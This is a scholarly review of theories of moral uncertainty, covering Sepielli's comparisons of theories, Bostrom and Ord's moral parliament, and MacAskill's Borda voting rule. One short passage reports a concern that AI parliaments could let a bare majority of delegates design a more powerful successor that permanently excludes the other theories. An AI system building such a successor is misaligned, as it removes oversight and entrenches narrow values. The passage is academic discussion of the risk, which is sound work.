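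They mainly answer that doubt about facts creates the same difficulty. For example, a person should not be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers. Whatever solves the problem for factual doubt should also solve it for moral theories, but they concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution.

They also observe that the infinity depends on how Doug compares the two theories. He assumed that a life is worth the same on both, which makes lying infinitely worse on absolutism than on utilitarianism. If he instead assumed that a lie is equally bad on both, saving a life would have only infinitesimal value on absolutism but huge value on utilitarianism. If he gives this second comparison even a small fraction of the credence he gives absolutism, he should tell the lie. They find the first comparison more natural but are not certain of it.

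### Sepielli's background ranking

Sepielli (2009), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do*, considered uncertainty about single claims of the form "A is better than B", which he called practical comparatives, rather than about whole theories. To maximise expected value, a person unsure about such a claim has to know how much better A is if the claim is true, and how much better B is if the opposite claim is true. Sepielli called the difficulty of relating these two amounts the Problem of Value Difference Comparisons.

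Sepielli proposed to relate the theories through judgements that the uncertain person does not doubt. She starts from a background ranking, a list of other acts whose order and spacing in value she is confident about. Then she adds conditional judgements about which item on the list the disputed act is equivalent to if each moral claim is true.

*Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, a later survey by Sepielli, illustrates the method with factory-farmed meat. A shopper is confident of the following ranking. This report adds the numbers for illustration, but the small first gap and the large second gap are Sepielli's.

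| Act in the background ranking | Value |
|---|---|
| Harmlessly raise the wages of unskilled workers | 1 |
| Buy an alternative to factory-farmed meat | 0 |
| Pay for the cruel treatment of human beings | −50 |

Buying the meat would slightly raise farm workers' wages. If mistreating animals is not morally like mistreating people, buying it is equivalent to the first act. If it is, buying the meat is equivalent to the third. Suppose her credence is 0.9 that the two are not alike and 0.1 that they are. The expected value of buying the meat is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1, against 0 for the alternative. She should buy the alternative unless her credence that they are alike falls below about 2 per cent.

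This method is attractive because the common scale comes from the shopper's own moral views. Sepielli calls such solutions endogenous. Lockhart's principle is exogenous because it imposes a scale from outside. What a person ought to do then depends partly on which scaling method she happens to adopt, though that choice seems irrelevant.

The method fails because two theories can agree on the order of three acts, and on the ratio of the gaps between them, without agreeing on the size of the gaps. Ord pointed this out to Sepielli in 2008, and the philosopher Brian Hedden later made the same objection in print. The table gives the gaps between five acts, from A (the best) to E (the worst), on two theories.

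| | A to B | B to C | C to D | D to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory X | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Theory Y | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

On both theories, the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. If that shared ranking fixed the scale, one point on X would be worth ten points on Y. But on both theories, the gap from C to D also equals the gap from D to E, and if that ranking fixed the scale, ten points on X would be worth one point on Y. These two exchange rates cannot both be right. Sepielli accepted the objection.

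Sepielli came to think that Ross's 2006 proposal was better because it based comparisons on values that two theories share, and not only on rankings. The two views about meat both include the badness of human pain and the importance of justice, which explain why cruelty to people comes so low on the list. Sepielli thinks shared values still do not fix the scale, since two theories could agree on the values and the ratios while everything mattered twice as much on one of them.

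Sepielli's replacement begins with a student who has never thought about factory farming. She reads about its methods and starts to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to human beings. She concludes that factory farming might be very serious, not that cruelty to human beings might be less serious than she had supposed. She therefore takes cruelty to people to be equally bad on both views, and Sepielli argues that this is part of the content of the views she is unsure about. Philosophers overlook this feature of a theory because it makes no difference to anyone who is certain which theory is true.

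The solution works best when one view grows out of another, as the student's second view grows out of her first. It helps much less when someone is torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, because she may have no settled idea of how the two compare. Sepielli accepts that many comparisons may be impossible or too rough to be useful. MacAskill and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 2020. They treat every rescaling of a theory as a separate theory, so the problem becomes deciding which versions deserve credence. They too would have a person change her existing beliefs as little as possible when she takes a new view seriously.

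### Doubt about the rule itself

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true may also be unsure how to act given that uncertainty. Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…*, describes Solomon, who must decide whether to jail a murderer called Norman. Solomon thinks retribution probably justifies jailing him. A writer on moral uncertainty tells Solomon to free Norman, because wrongly jailing him would be worse than wrongly freeing him.

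Suppose Solomon has credence 0.7 that retribution justifies jail. Wrongly freeing Norman would have a badness of 1, and wrongly jailing him a badness of 5. The expected badness is 0.7 for freeing him and 1.5 for jailing him, so Solomon should free him if he wants to maximise expected value. But suppose he also doubts that rule, and gives it a credence of 0.4 against 0.6 for My Favourite Theory. If he follows the rule he finds more probable, he jails Norman. He could doubt this last step too, and so on without end.

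This raises two problems. The first is that rules at different levels can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Sepielli distinguishes two conceptions of rationality. In the perspectival sense, which concerns how things look from Solomon's own point of view, neither jailing Norman nor freeing him is rational. In the systemic sense, there may be no single rational act, but several orders of rationality that conflict and have no common measure.

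Sepielli defends this apparent concession by arguing that Solomon can never experience the conflict as a dilemma. If Solomon is certain of a rule at one level, he can act on it and doesn't need a higher one. If he is uncertain, he can't rely on the rules at that level and must look higher. So he is never certain of two rules that require different acts.

The second problem is that Solomon may never reach a rule he is certain of. He would then have to act without guidance, which theories of moral uncertainty were supposed to prevent. In another short 2014 essay, *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, Sepielli considers the reply that in practice people eventually stop doubting. A guitarist might not bet her life on the names of the strings, but she plays a chord without hesitating, and people need rules only for the doubts they consciously feel. Sepielli finds this true but unsatisfying. If a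 doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for your child, you would not be reassured to learn that her doubts vanished after a large coffee, because feeling confident does not make her less reckless.

His own answer is more modest. Someone who acts without guidance is usually following some rule that she has not examined. Once she knows that other rules are plausible, she does better to take account of them all than to act as if hers were the only one, even if she has not examined her method of combining them either. She still makes a leap, but only after weighing the rules she finds plausible. He adds in the survey that rules at successive levels are likely to converge on the same act, or at least to exclude most of the alternatives. Solomon, for example, may never settle whether to jail Norman or free him, but he can still be sure that he should not torture him.

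Sepielli also denies that the regress is a special problem for theories of moral uncertainty. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million dollars would pay for a device to deflect it. Almost everyone would build the device. Yet a person can doubt the rule she uses to weigh small chances of disaster, and then doubt the rule for handling that doubt. If the regress were a good reason to ignore moral uncertainty, it would be an equally good reason to ignore uncertainty about asteroids. This is a fair reply to critics who accept expected-value reasoning about facts but reject it for morality, though it does not show that anyone can escape the regress. Tarsney devoted a chapter of his 2017 dissertation to the problem, including a section on Sepielli's view.

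### Ross's return to the subject

Ross lists only three of his publications under moral uncertainty, and the first two are nineteen years apart. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (*Philosophical Review*, 2025), Joe Horton and Ross argue that the dominant views have at least three major faults: they are too demanding, leave no room for supererogation, and give no answer to people who have some credence in indeterminate theories.

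Lockhart's rules showed the first two faults when applied to charity. The third resembles the infection problem that MacAskill raised against Ross in 2013, since expected value is hard to calculate when a theory does not settle how good the options are. Horton and Ross offer a single account based on the preferences a person may permissibly have, and they say it solves all three. In 2006 Ross was willing to consider accepting a Pascalian conclusion that most people would find absurd, but he now counts excessive demands as a reason to look for a different theory.

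The third item is "Evaluative Uncertainty", a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026). Lockhart complained in 2000 that moral philosophers neglected the subject, and it now has a chapter in a general reference work on normative ethics. The philosopher who wrote the chapter was working on the subject before the Oxford group published its main work.

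## The moral parliament of Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord

Ross and Sepielli both needed a way to compare the stakes on different moral theories. In 2006, the year of Ross's article, Nick Bostrom suggested a method that did not need one. A person who is unsure which theory is true imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. According to Newberry and Ord, Toby Ord then helped Bostrom develop the idea. Effective altruists often mentioned it, but nobody stated it formally until 2021, and for most of that time the main source was a short blog post.

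### The 2009 post

Bostrom described the parliament in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 1 January 2009. He began with the difficulty of applying ordinary expected-utility reasoning to moral theories. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of happiness, and average utilitarians want the highest average. Suppose you could create a happy person who would be less happy than everyone else. Doing so would add 5 units to total happiness and lower the average by 2. Bostrom asked how your decision should depend on the probability you give each theory.

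This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Hudson and Gracely had published on it and Lockhart had proposed a solution in a book, but Bostrom named no earlier writer on moral uncertainty. He said that he and Ord were working on a paper and had arguments against several other solutions, but he didn't say who had proposed them. He described the parliament as the best they had managed so far, called it a metaphor, not an exact theory, and asked for improvements.

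In Bostrom's example, you give 90 per cent credence to egoism, the view that you should pursue only your own interests, and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism. Under My Favourite Theory, you would live entirely selfishly. In the parliament, the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on most questions to get their way on the few that matter most to them. He thought you might donate part of your income to research on threats to human survival and otherwise live as an egoist.

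In one of the post's 71 comments, a reader proposed representing every moral theory as a utility function. Bostrom replied that someone with even 0.01 per cent credence in a Kantian view on which lying is infinitely bad could then never lie. Ross had raised this problem, known as fanaticism, in *Ethics* less than three years earlier, but Bostrom's reply did not mention him.

Bostrom also admitted that the parliament was "far from a complete formal model". He and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. They wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had not fully worked out what that would involve. Yudkowsky saw a similar difficulty, since real negotiators sometimes threaten to do something terrible unless the others give way, and delegates for moral theories should not.

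### Why the delegates expect a lottery

Bostrom added one device to ordinary parliamentary procedure. The delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

Suppose a woman must choose one cause to leave money to in her will. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that says people matter far more than animals, and 0.4 in a theory that says animals matter far more than people.

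| | People matter more (0.6) | Animals matter more (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Build a hospital | 10 | 1 |
| Build an animal shelter | 1 | 10 |
| Clean up a polluted river | 6 | 6 |

She imagines 60 delegates for the first theory and 40 for the second. If the 60 knew that the largest vote would win, they could choose the hospital and ignore everyone else. But they expect a lottery, so they think the shelter has a 40 per cent chance. Without a deal, they expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, and the other side expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. If all 40 animal delegates and 40 of the people delegates vote for the river, and the remaining 20 vote for the hospital, the two sides expect 6.8 and 5, so both gain. The river wins with 80 votes, and the woman pays to clean it up.

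Because the lottery is imaginary, she doesn't risk ending up with an option that hardly any delegate supports. But the device works by misleading the majority. They end up with 6, less than they expected without a deal, when they could have had 10 if they had known the real rule. Newberry and Ord accept this. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

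### The 2014 attempt to formalise the model

In 2014 a LessWrong member invited readers to help turn the parliament metaphor into a proper theory. The post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, borrowed its format from the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a problem in blog comments, each adding a small step.

The organiser copied over an objection that a reader called Harras had posted under Bostrom's article. Suppose five options are almost equally good on most theories, and a sixth is terrible on all but one. Each of the five has the support of 16 per cent of the delegates, and the sixth has 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent could defeat the terrible option by uniting behind one of the five, but they see no point because they expect a lottery, in which it would have a 20 per cent chance either way. Unless they can persuade the 20 per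 cent to accept something else, they divide their votes, the terrible option wins the actual count by 20 to 16, and the person does what she is 80 per cent sure is terrible.

One participant answered that the parliament could vote on two options at a time, or use approval voting, in which each delegate may support several options. Another suggested eliminating options in rounds and giving the delegates amnesia, so that they would treat each round as the only one. Approval voting would solve the problem in Harras's example if the 80 per cent approved all five good options. But it would change how the delegates bargain, and nobody worked out the consequences.

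A different objection is that the parliament takes account of how much is at stake only when delegates can give way on one question to win on another. Someone might have a single decision to make, perhaps on her deathbed. On theory 1, option A is vastly worse than option B. On theory 2, which she finds slightly more probable, A is a tiny bit better. The delegates for theory 1 have no other votes to trade, so A wins. The same happens to the diner choosing between meat and tofu if dinner is the only item on the agenda. Sixty delegates slightly prefer meat and 40 think it terrible, so she eats meat, just as she would under My Favourite Theory.

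Participants suggested several repairs. The agenda could include dummy bills that nobody would carry out, so that the losing side had something to offer. The delegates could agree on a policy for all possible decisions before learning which one they would face. Or the parliament could measure how strongly each delegate felt, although this risks bringing back the comparisons between theories that the parliament was meant to avoid.

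Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was writing a paper with Ord and MacAskill, sketched an argument that the parliament can produce the same cycle as My Favourite Option. The three theories rank A, B and C as before, and each has a third of the delegates. When only two options are available, the delegates have no third option to compromise on, so the one that two thirds of them prefer wins, and bargaining doesn't break the cycle.

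Only one of the main objections was specific to AI. It came from workshops in Boston whose participants had studied parliaments as a way to give an AI system its values. If such a system designed a more powerful successor, delegates with 51 of the 100 votes could approve one that represented only their own theories, permanently excluding the other 49. The participants had found no voting rule that reliably prevented this. Someone replied that the delegates could promise in advance never to support such a plan, but a group that expected to win might refuse.

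The participants drew on economics, including John Nash's theory of bargaining and Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One participant had co-written a paper on a related parliament that answered objections from the philosopher David Sobel. But nobody mentioned Lockhart, Ross or Sepielli, and the thread ended without agreement on a model.

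### Two complaints in 2019

Five years later, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, asked effective altruists for a better source. People in the movement often referred to the parliament, but he could find no paper that developed the idea in detail. The most cited source was still Bostrom's post, and the only others he had found were a set of slides and the 2014 thread.

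Others told Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, about a new manuscript, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), which replaced the parliament's voting with Nash's bargaining theory. He answered that it did not address what he considered a central open problem.

Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, had described the problem five years earlier. "Astronomical waste" is the value lost if humanity never uses the resources of space. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be small or vast, and a vast one could support a million times as many happy lives. Utilitarian delegates would trade their votes on what to do in a small universe for extra votes on what to do in a vast one. Delegates whose theories put little weight on the number of future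 lives would accept. If you then learn that the universe is small, the utilitarians have no votes left, and you should hardly care about the lives it could support.

If the delegates start bargaining only after you learn the size of the universe, the utilitarians keep their votes and you should care much more. Bostrom had not specified when the bargaining takes place. Dai thought the question had important practical consequences and found it strange that philosophers had done so little work on it. It did not seem to come up in Sepielli's or MacAskill's dissertation, and Ord had told him that a forthcoming book on moral uncertainty contained nothing particularly relevant. Dai, an alignment-adjacent writer with no post in philosophy, knew the academic work and was complaining about a gap in it. This is only one exchange, but it is evidence against the claim that the community had never looked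 at that work.

### The 2021 technical report

Newberry and Ord later formally presented the parliament in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, without Bostrom as a co-author. They kept his combination of an imaginary lottery and a real count, and called the lottery procedure "proportional chances voting". They regard the parliament as a family of possible methods and tentatively favour this one.

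Their main example is Kira, who must order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views.

| | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrates' welfare matters too | 30% | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
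| All animals' welfare matters | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira orders the pie. Under My Favourite Option, she orders the linguine, which has a 30 + 20 = 50 per cent chance of being permissible. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she probably orders the curry, because the other dishes may be gravely wrong and she gives up only a little pleasure by choosing the curry.

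Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry too. Sixty of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, and the ten who speak for all animals also strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict.

Their prediction is doubtful if the parliament is voting only on dinner. The curry is the worst option for the 40 human-welfare delegates, and the 30 vertebrate delegates prefer the linguine. Neither group gains by switching to the curry, so it can get at most 30 votes. A deal over the linguine is more likely. The 20 anti-pork delegates don't mind which of the other two dishes she eats, so they could promise to support the linguine if some of the human-welfare delegates gave up the pie. The curry has a better chance if the parliament is also voting on other matters. The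 human-welfare delegates have little at stake in one meal and might accept the curry in return for support on, say, a hospital.

### The case against maximising expected choiceworthiness

Newberry and Ord treat maximising expected choiceworthiness as the parliament's main rival and claim that the parliament has three theoretical advantages over it. The first is that the parliament doesn't require comparing stakes across theories. The credence in a theory determines how many delegates it gets, and each delegate needs to know only how much the options differ on her own theory.

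They also argue that the parliament is less open to fanaticism. The doctrine about soya that determined the diner's order would have only one delegate in a thousand, however high its stakes. That delegate could use all her influence on soya, but would have none left for anything else.

Their third claim is that the parliament is better at finding compromises. If the figures for the legacy share a common scale, the hospital has an expected choiceworthiness of 6.4 and the river 6, so the woman builds the hospital if she maximises expected choiceworthiness. She would choose the river only if each theory had between about 44 and 56 per cent of the weight. The parliament chose the river even though the theories had 60 and 40 per cent of the delegates.

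Suppose instead that the river scored 5 on each theory. No choice of weights would now make it best, because the hospital or the shelter would always score higher. Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage of the parliament that some versions could still choose such an option. But their preferred version would not choose it if the delegates maximise their expected results. With the parliament evenly split, each side would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 from the lottery, so neither would settle for 5. The advantage is real for compromises like the original river, but narrower than they suggest.

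They also claim that a person might make better decisions in practice with a parliament, even if maximising expected choiceworthiness were the correct standard. Their reason is that few people can estimate choiceworthiness on several theories and convert the results to one scale, but most can imagine an argument between delegates.

### One decision at a time, or a whole life

Newberry and Ord call the voting cycle a major theoretical defect. They connect it with a result about uncertainty over facts that Nick Beckstead proved in his 2013 dissertation. He showed that any way of handling such uncertainty is reckless, recommending that we risk almost everything for a tiny chance of something enormous, or timid, rejecting even very good risks, or inconsistent in its preferences from one choice to the next. Newberry and Ord infer that a method that avoids fanaticism will almost inevitably have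 a fault like the cycle.

The damage depends on how much the parliament decides at once. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates, and the parliament votes on three projects. The figures show how much better or worse each project is than doing nothing.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Project 2 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Project 3 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
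| All three | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the parliament considers each project separately, each one fails because two thirds of the delegates oppose it. The person then does none of them, although doing all three scores 8 points higher under every theory. If the delegates consider the projects together, they can trade votes and approve all three.

The same reasoning applies to any two decisions a person might face. She can avoid the problem completely only if a single session of the parliament settles every decision in her life, and nobody could work out what it would decide. Lockhart's Principle of Equity led to the same difficulty, since the council leader was safe only if she treated all her choices as one. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options reasonably clear. This is sensible advice, but she can still suffer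 the losses in the table whenever related decisions arise far apart. Newberry and Ord also take the choice situation as given when the parliament meets, so they do not answer Dai's question about when the bargaining happens.

Another weakness comes from the analogy with a parliament. Maximising expected choiceworthiness extends a decision theory that most philosophers and economists already accept for factual uncertainty. Political theory has no equally accepted model of a parliament, and Newberry and Ord suspect that specifying the moral parliament completely might require solving the problem of ideal government.

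Newberry and Ord also propose the parliament as a general framework in which the older rules differ only in procedure. Under My Favourite Theory, the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is approval voting without deals. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. If each delegate must score her worst option 0 and her best option 1, the result is essentially Lockhart's Principle of Equity. Newberry and Ord recognise that a sceptic could take these equivalences as evidence that the parliament adds little, since almost any rule can be redescribed as some kind of vote.

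### Applying the four tests

The 2009 post and the 2021 technical report do not get the same results.

| | 2009 post | 2021 technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Was there earlier work? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the writers cite it? | No | Yes |
| Did it pass peer review? | No | No |
| Did philosophers outside the group respond? | Apparently very little | Yes, though the clearest case has ties to effective altruism |

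Bostrom restated a known problem without crediting the earlier work, though his solution seems to have been new. Lockhart had likened the equal treatment of moral theories to an election, but his version had no delegates who could trade votes.

By 2008 Ord had already found the flaw in Sepielli's proposal for comparing theories, so at least one of the two collaborators knew current academic work before the post appeared. Ignorance therefore does not explain the missing citations, and a blog post is not expected to have a bibliography. But readers could not learn from the post that the subject had a literature, and five years later the LessWrong participants were still working without it.

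Newberry and Ord cite work ranging from Medina in 1577 to recent critics who deny that moral uncertainty should affect how we act. They list Lockhart's 1977 paper but omit his book and all of Sepielli's work. Still, the literature shaped their argument, since they defend the parliament by showing how it handles the published objections to its rivals and use Beckstead's result to explain its worst fault.

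The paper Bostrom promised to write with Ord seems never to have appeared. For the original idea, Newberry and Ord cite only the blog post, which they describe as brief and informal. Their own text does not seem to have been published in a journal. Oxford's research archive lists it as a working paper, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, still cited it as a technical report.

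That article did pass peer review, at the philosophy journal *Ergo*. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant call the parliament an early and still underdeveloped proposal, and note that Newberry and Ord never say which formal model of bargaining the delegates should follow. They use a similar approach for choices between options that a person cannot divide or combine. None of the three worked on the parliament with Bostrom or Ord, but they were not complete outsiders, since Plant was at Oxford and he and Lloyd had funding from two organisations in the effective altruism movement. The idea has also spread beyond philosophy. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler have proposed a parliament with AI models as its delegates.

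## William MacAskill's voting rule and the 2020 book

The moral parliament appeared only in a blog post and a technical report. William MacAskill developed a simpler voting idea in his doctorate, journal articles and a book from Oxford University Press. His idea deals with moral theories that rank a person's options without measuring how much better one is than another. Someone who is unsure which of these theories is true can treat each one as a voter and give it a share of the vote equal to her credence in it. She then counts the votes using a method that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century.

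### The route into print

MacAskill finished his thesis, *Normative Uncertainty*, at Oxford in February 2014 under the supervision of Krister Bykvist and John Broome. In it, MacAskill (2014) writes that he would not have had the confidence to take up the subject without a five-hour first meeting with Toby Ord in a graveyard at St Edmund Hall, an Oxford college.

The thesis became the basis of *Moral Uncertainty*, which MacAskill published with Bykvist and Ord in 2020. In the acknowledgements, they explain where the material came from. Chapter 2 is largely MacAskill and Ord's 2018 *Noûs* article, *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* Most of chapter 3, on voting, had appeared in *Mind* in 2016. The *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper behind chapter 4, and part of chapter 6 had appeared in *Ethics* in 2013 as MacAskill's reply to Ross. Chapter 7 came from two articles by Bykvist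 and Jonas Olson. All the other chapters also draw on the thesis, many passages of which had cited unpublished work by Ord.

Referees for philosophy journals had therefore examined most of the central arguments before the book came out. At least one referee's objection, described below, led MacAskill to defend a change to his rule.

### Different rules for different theories

Earlier writers mostly assumed that a single rule had to cover every case. So if maximising expected choiceworthiness required comparisons between theories that nobody could make, a person could not hedge at all. Hudson and Gracely accepted that conclusion. But Ross thought that most choices would have no rational basis without such comparisons, and took this as a reason to believe that the comparisons are possible. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Broome called the problem "devastating" for the whole project,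 and Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher to whom they dedicated the book, called it "fatal".

They answer that the right rule depends on how much information the theories supply.

| What the theories supply | What the person should do |
|---|---|
| The size of the gaps between options, on a common scale | Maximise expected choiceworthiness |
| The size of the gaps, but no common scale | Give each theory's scores the same variance, then maximise |
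| Only a ranking of the options | Use the Borda rule |

A utilitarian can use gambles to measure how much better one outcome is than another. If saving Ann for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving both Bob and Carol and otherwise saving nobody, then the gap between saving nobody and saving Ann equals the gap between saving Ann and saving the other two. On the 2020 book's reading, Immanuel Kant's ethics has no such measure. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Anyone with some credence in Kant's theory therefore cannot calculate an expected value across all her theories.

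The table covers only three of the possible combinations, and the authors leave several others for later work. Most people will also have credence in theories of more than one kind, a complication voting theorists rarely face.

### The Borda rule

An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. Its total is the sum of its scores on all the theories, each multiplied by your credence in that theory. The option with the highest total wins.

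In a case adapted from MacAskill's, a judge is almost sure that a man on trial for murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. If she orders a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. Of these three options, the one a theory ranks first scores 2, the second 0 and the third −2.

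| | Credence | Convict (A) | Retrial (B) | Acquit (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: A, B, C | 0.40 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Theory based on duties: C, B, A | 0.35 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Common-sense morality: B, C, A | 0.25 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The judge should order a retrial. Under My Favourite Theory she would convict an innocent man, because she has the most credence in utilitarianism. She would also convict him under My Favourite Option, because conviction is the option most likely to be best. The usual complaint that these rules ignore how much is at stake does not apply here, because the theories do not measure stakes. MacAskill objects instead that the rules ignore how each theory ranks the options below its first choice. The judge is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and 60 per cent sure that conviction is the worst option.

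Voting theorists often prefer a different family of methods, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, in which any option that wins every head-to-head contest must win overall. The judge would still order a retrial under these methods, because a retrial beats conviction by 0.60 to 0.40 and acquittal by 0.65 to 0.35. MacAskill rejects them all because they can give perverse results when a person changes her mind about which theory is true.

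He shows this with a military commander who must take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (A), bomb an arms factory to limit the fighting (B), go in moderately armed (C), or go in heavily armed and kill all the enemy soldiers (D). After hearing new arguments, she becomes more confident in theory 5.

| | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
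| Theory 1 | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Theory 2 | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Theory 3 | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Theory 4 | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Theory 5 | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

One Condorcet method, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. This is D before the commander becomes more confident in theory 5 and B afterwards, even though theory 5 ranks B below D. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves her from A to D, which theory 5 ranks higher. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that under every Condorcet method, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to an option which that theory ranks lower.

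MacAskill's second condition is that all of a person's options should tie if, for every pair of them, she thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young had shown in 1974 that, among methods that award points for places in a ranking, only Borda's meets this condition.

### Counting the options

The philosopher Graham Oddie and an anonymous referee raised an objection that MacAskill thought would be devastating if he could not answer it. In their example, a runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can save them by flicking a switch, which would kill one person on another track, or by pushing a large man in front of the train. She has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, the push second and doing nothing last. She has credence 0.3 in each of two Kantian theories. Both rank doing nothing first, but one ranks the switch and the push equally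 and the other ranks the push last. Under MacAskill's voting rule, the switch wins with a score of 0.5, against 0.4 for doing nothing and −0.9 for the push.

Now suppose the switch works whether she flicks it to the left or to the right. If these count as two options, doing nothing ranks above one more option on the Kantian theories, and its score rises to 0.6. Each way of flicking the switch still scores 0.5, so under the voting rule Sophie should now do nothing and let five people die.

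Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested repairing the rule by giving each option a size. An option's score then depends on the total size of the options below and above it. When an option divides in two, its size divides as well, so the left and right flicks together count for as much as the single flick did, and the rule gives its original verdict again. Sizes also let the rule cover infinitely many options, which answers another referee's objection. MacAskill did not say how to measure an option's size. He thought a full defence of any one measure would take volumes, and that an intuitive sense of size was enough in practice.

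Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, published in the same journal as the voting proposal, doubted that any natural measure of an option's size would work. He argued that the rule's verdicts would still depend implausibly on irrelevant facts about the situation. Sophie's case supports him. If the three sizes add up to 1, flipping the switch beats doing nothing only when pushing the man has a size above 2/7, or about 0.29. Whether she saves the five can therefore depend on the size of pushing, even though no theory she believes in ranks pushing first and she can't work out its size from her moral beliefs or from the danger to the people on the tracks.

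Tarsney also objected that the rule seems to assign amounts of value to theories that contain only rankings. For example, someone might be evenly split between a theory that ranks three options A, B, C and another that ranks them C, B, A. The rule gives all three options a score of 0. A cautious person might prefer B, since it is not the worst option on either theory. MacAskill answers that if people should be neutral about risk when they maximise expected choiceworthiness, they should be neutral here too. But risk neutrality produces a tie if B lies halfway between the best and the worst option on each theory, and a ranking alone does not determine where B lies.

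Tarsney proposed returning to a Condorcet method, the McKelvey uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats that option head to head and also beats everything that option beats. A person may choose any option that no other option covers. The rule still requires the judge to order a retrial. It lets the commander choose A, B or D before she hears the new arguments, and A, C or D afterwards. The change replaces B with C, which theory 5 ranks first, so MacAskill's example does not count against this rule. Tarsney claims only that the rule mostly escapes the objection. It is also less decisive, since it leaves the commander three of her four options.

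Another problem with the Borda rule, shared by Lockhart's Principle of Equity, is that removing an option it would have rejected can change which option it selects. In one of MacAskill's examples, a manager must hire one of three applicants. He has credence 0.3 in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 0.3 in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 0.4 in one that ranks them C, A, B. Applicant C wins with a score of 0.2, against 0 for A and −0.2 for B. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, so the manager should hire B instead.

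MacAskill accepts this result. By a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem, any method that avoids it must violate another condition he thinks essential, such as that no single theory should always determine the outcome. He adds that voting theorists dislike this feature partly because voters can exploit it by misreporting their preferences, which moral theories cannot do. This is a reasonable defence against other voting rules, but it does not answer a philosopher who thinks that a person should not decide by a vote among moral theories at all.

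### My Favourite Theory and the counting of theories

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* in 2014, arguing that nobody can compare choiceworthiness across theories. Their version elaborates on the plain rule to repair two defects.

The first defect appears when two theories tie. John is evenly split between a radical view that permits him to sabotage abortion clinics and a view on which abortion is a woman's choice. If he may follow either theory at any time, he can sabotage a clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore forbid him to switch to the theory he has violated more recently. The second defect appears when a person's favourite theory permits two options and another theory condemns one of them. She should avoid the condemned option, so Gustafsson and Torpman have her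 consult her second-favourite theory, then her third, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues say these repairs were a response to criticisms they had made in unpublished work or in conversation.

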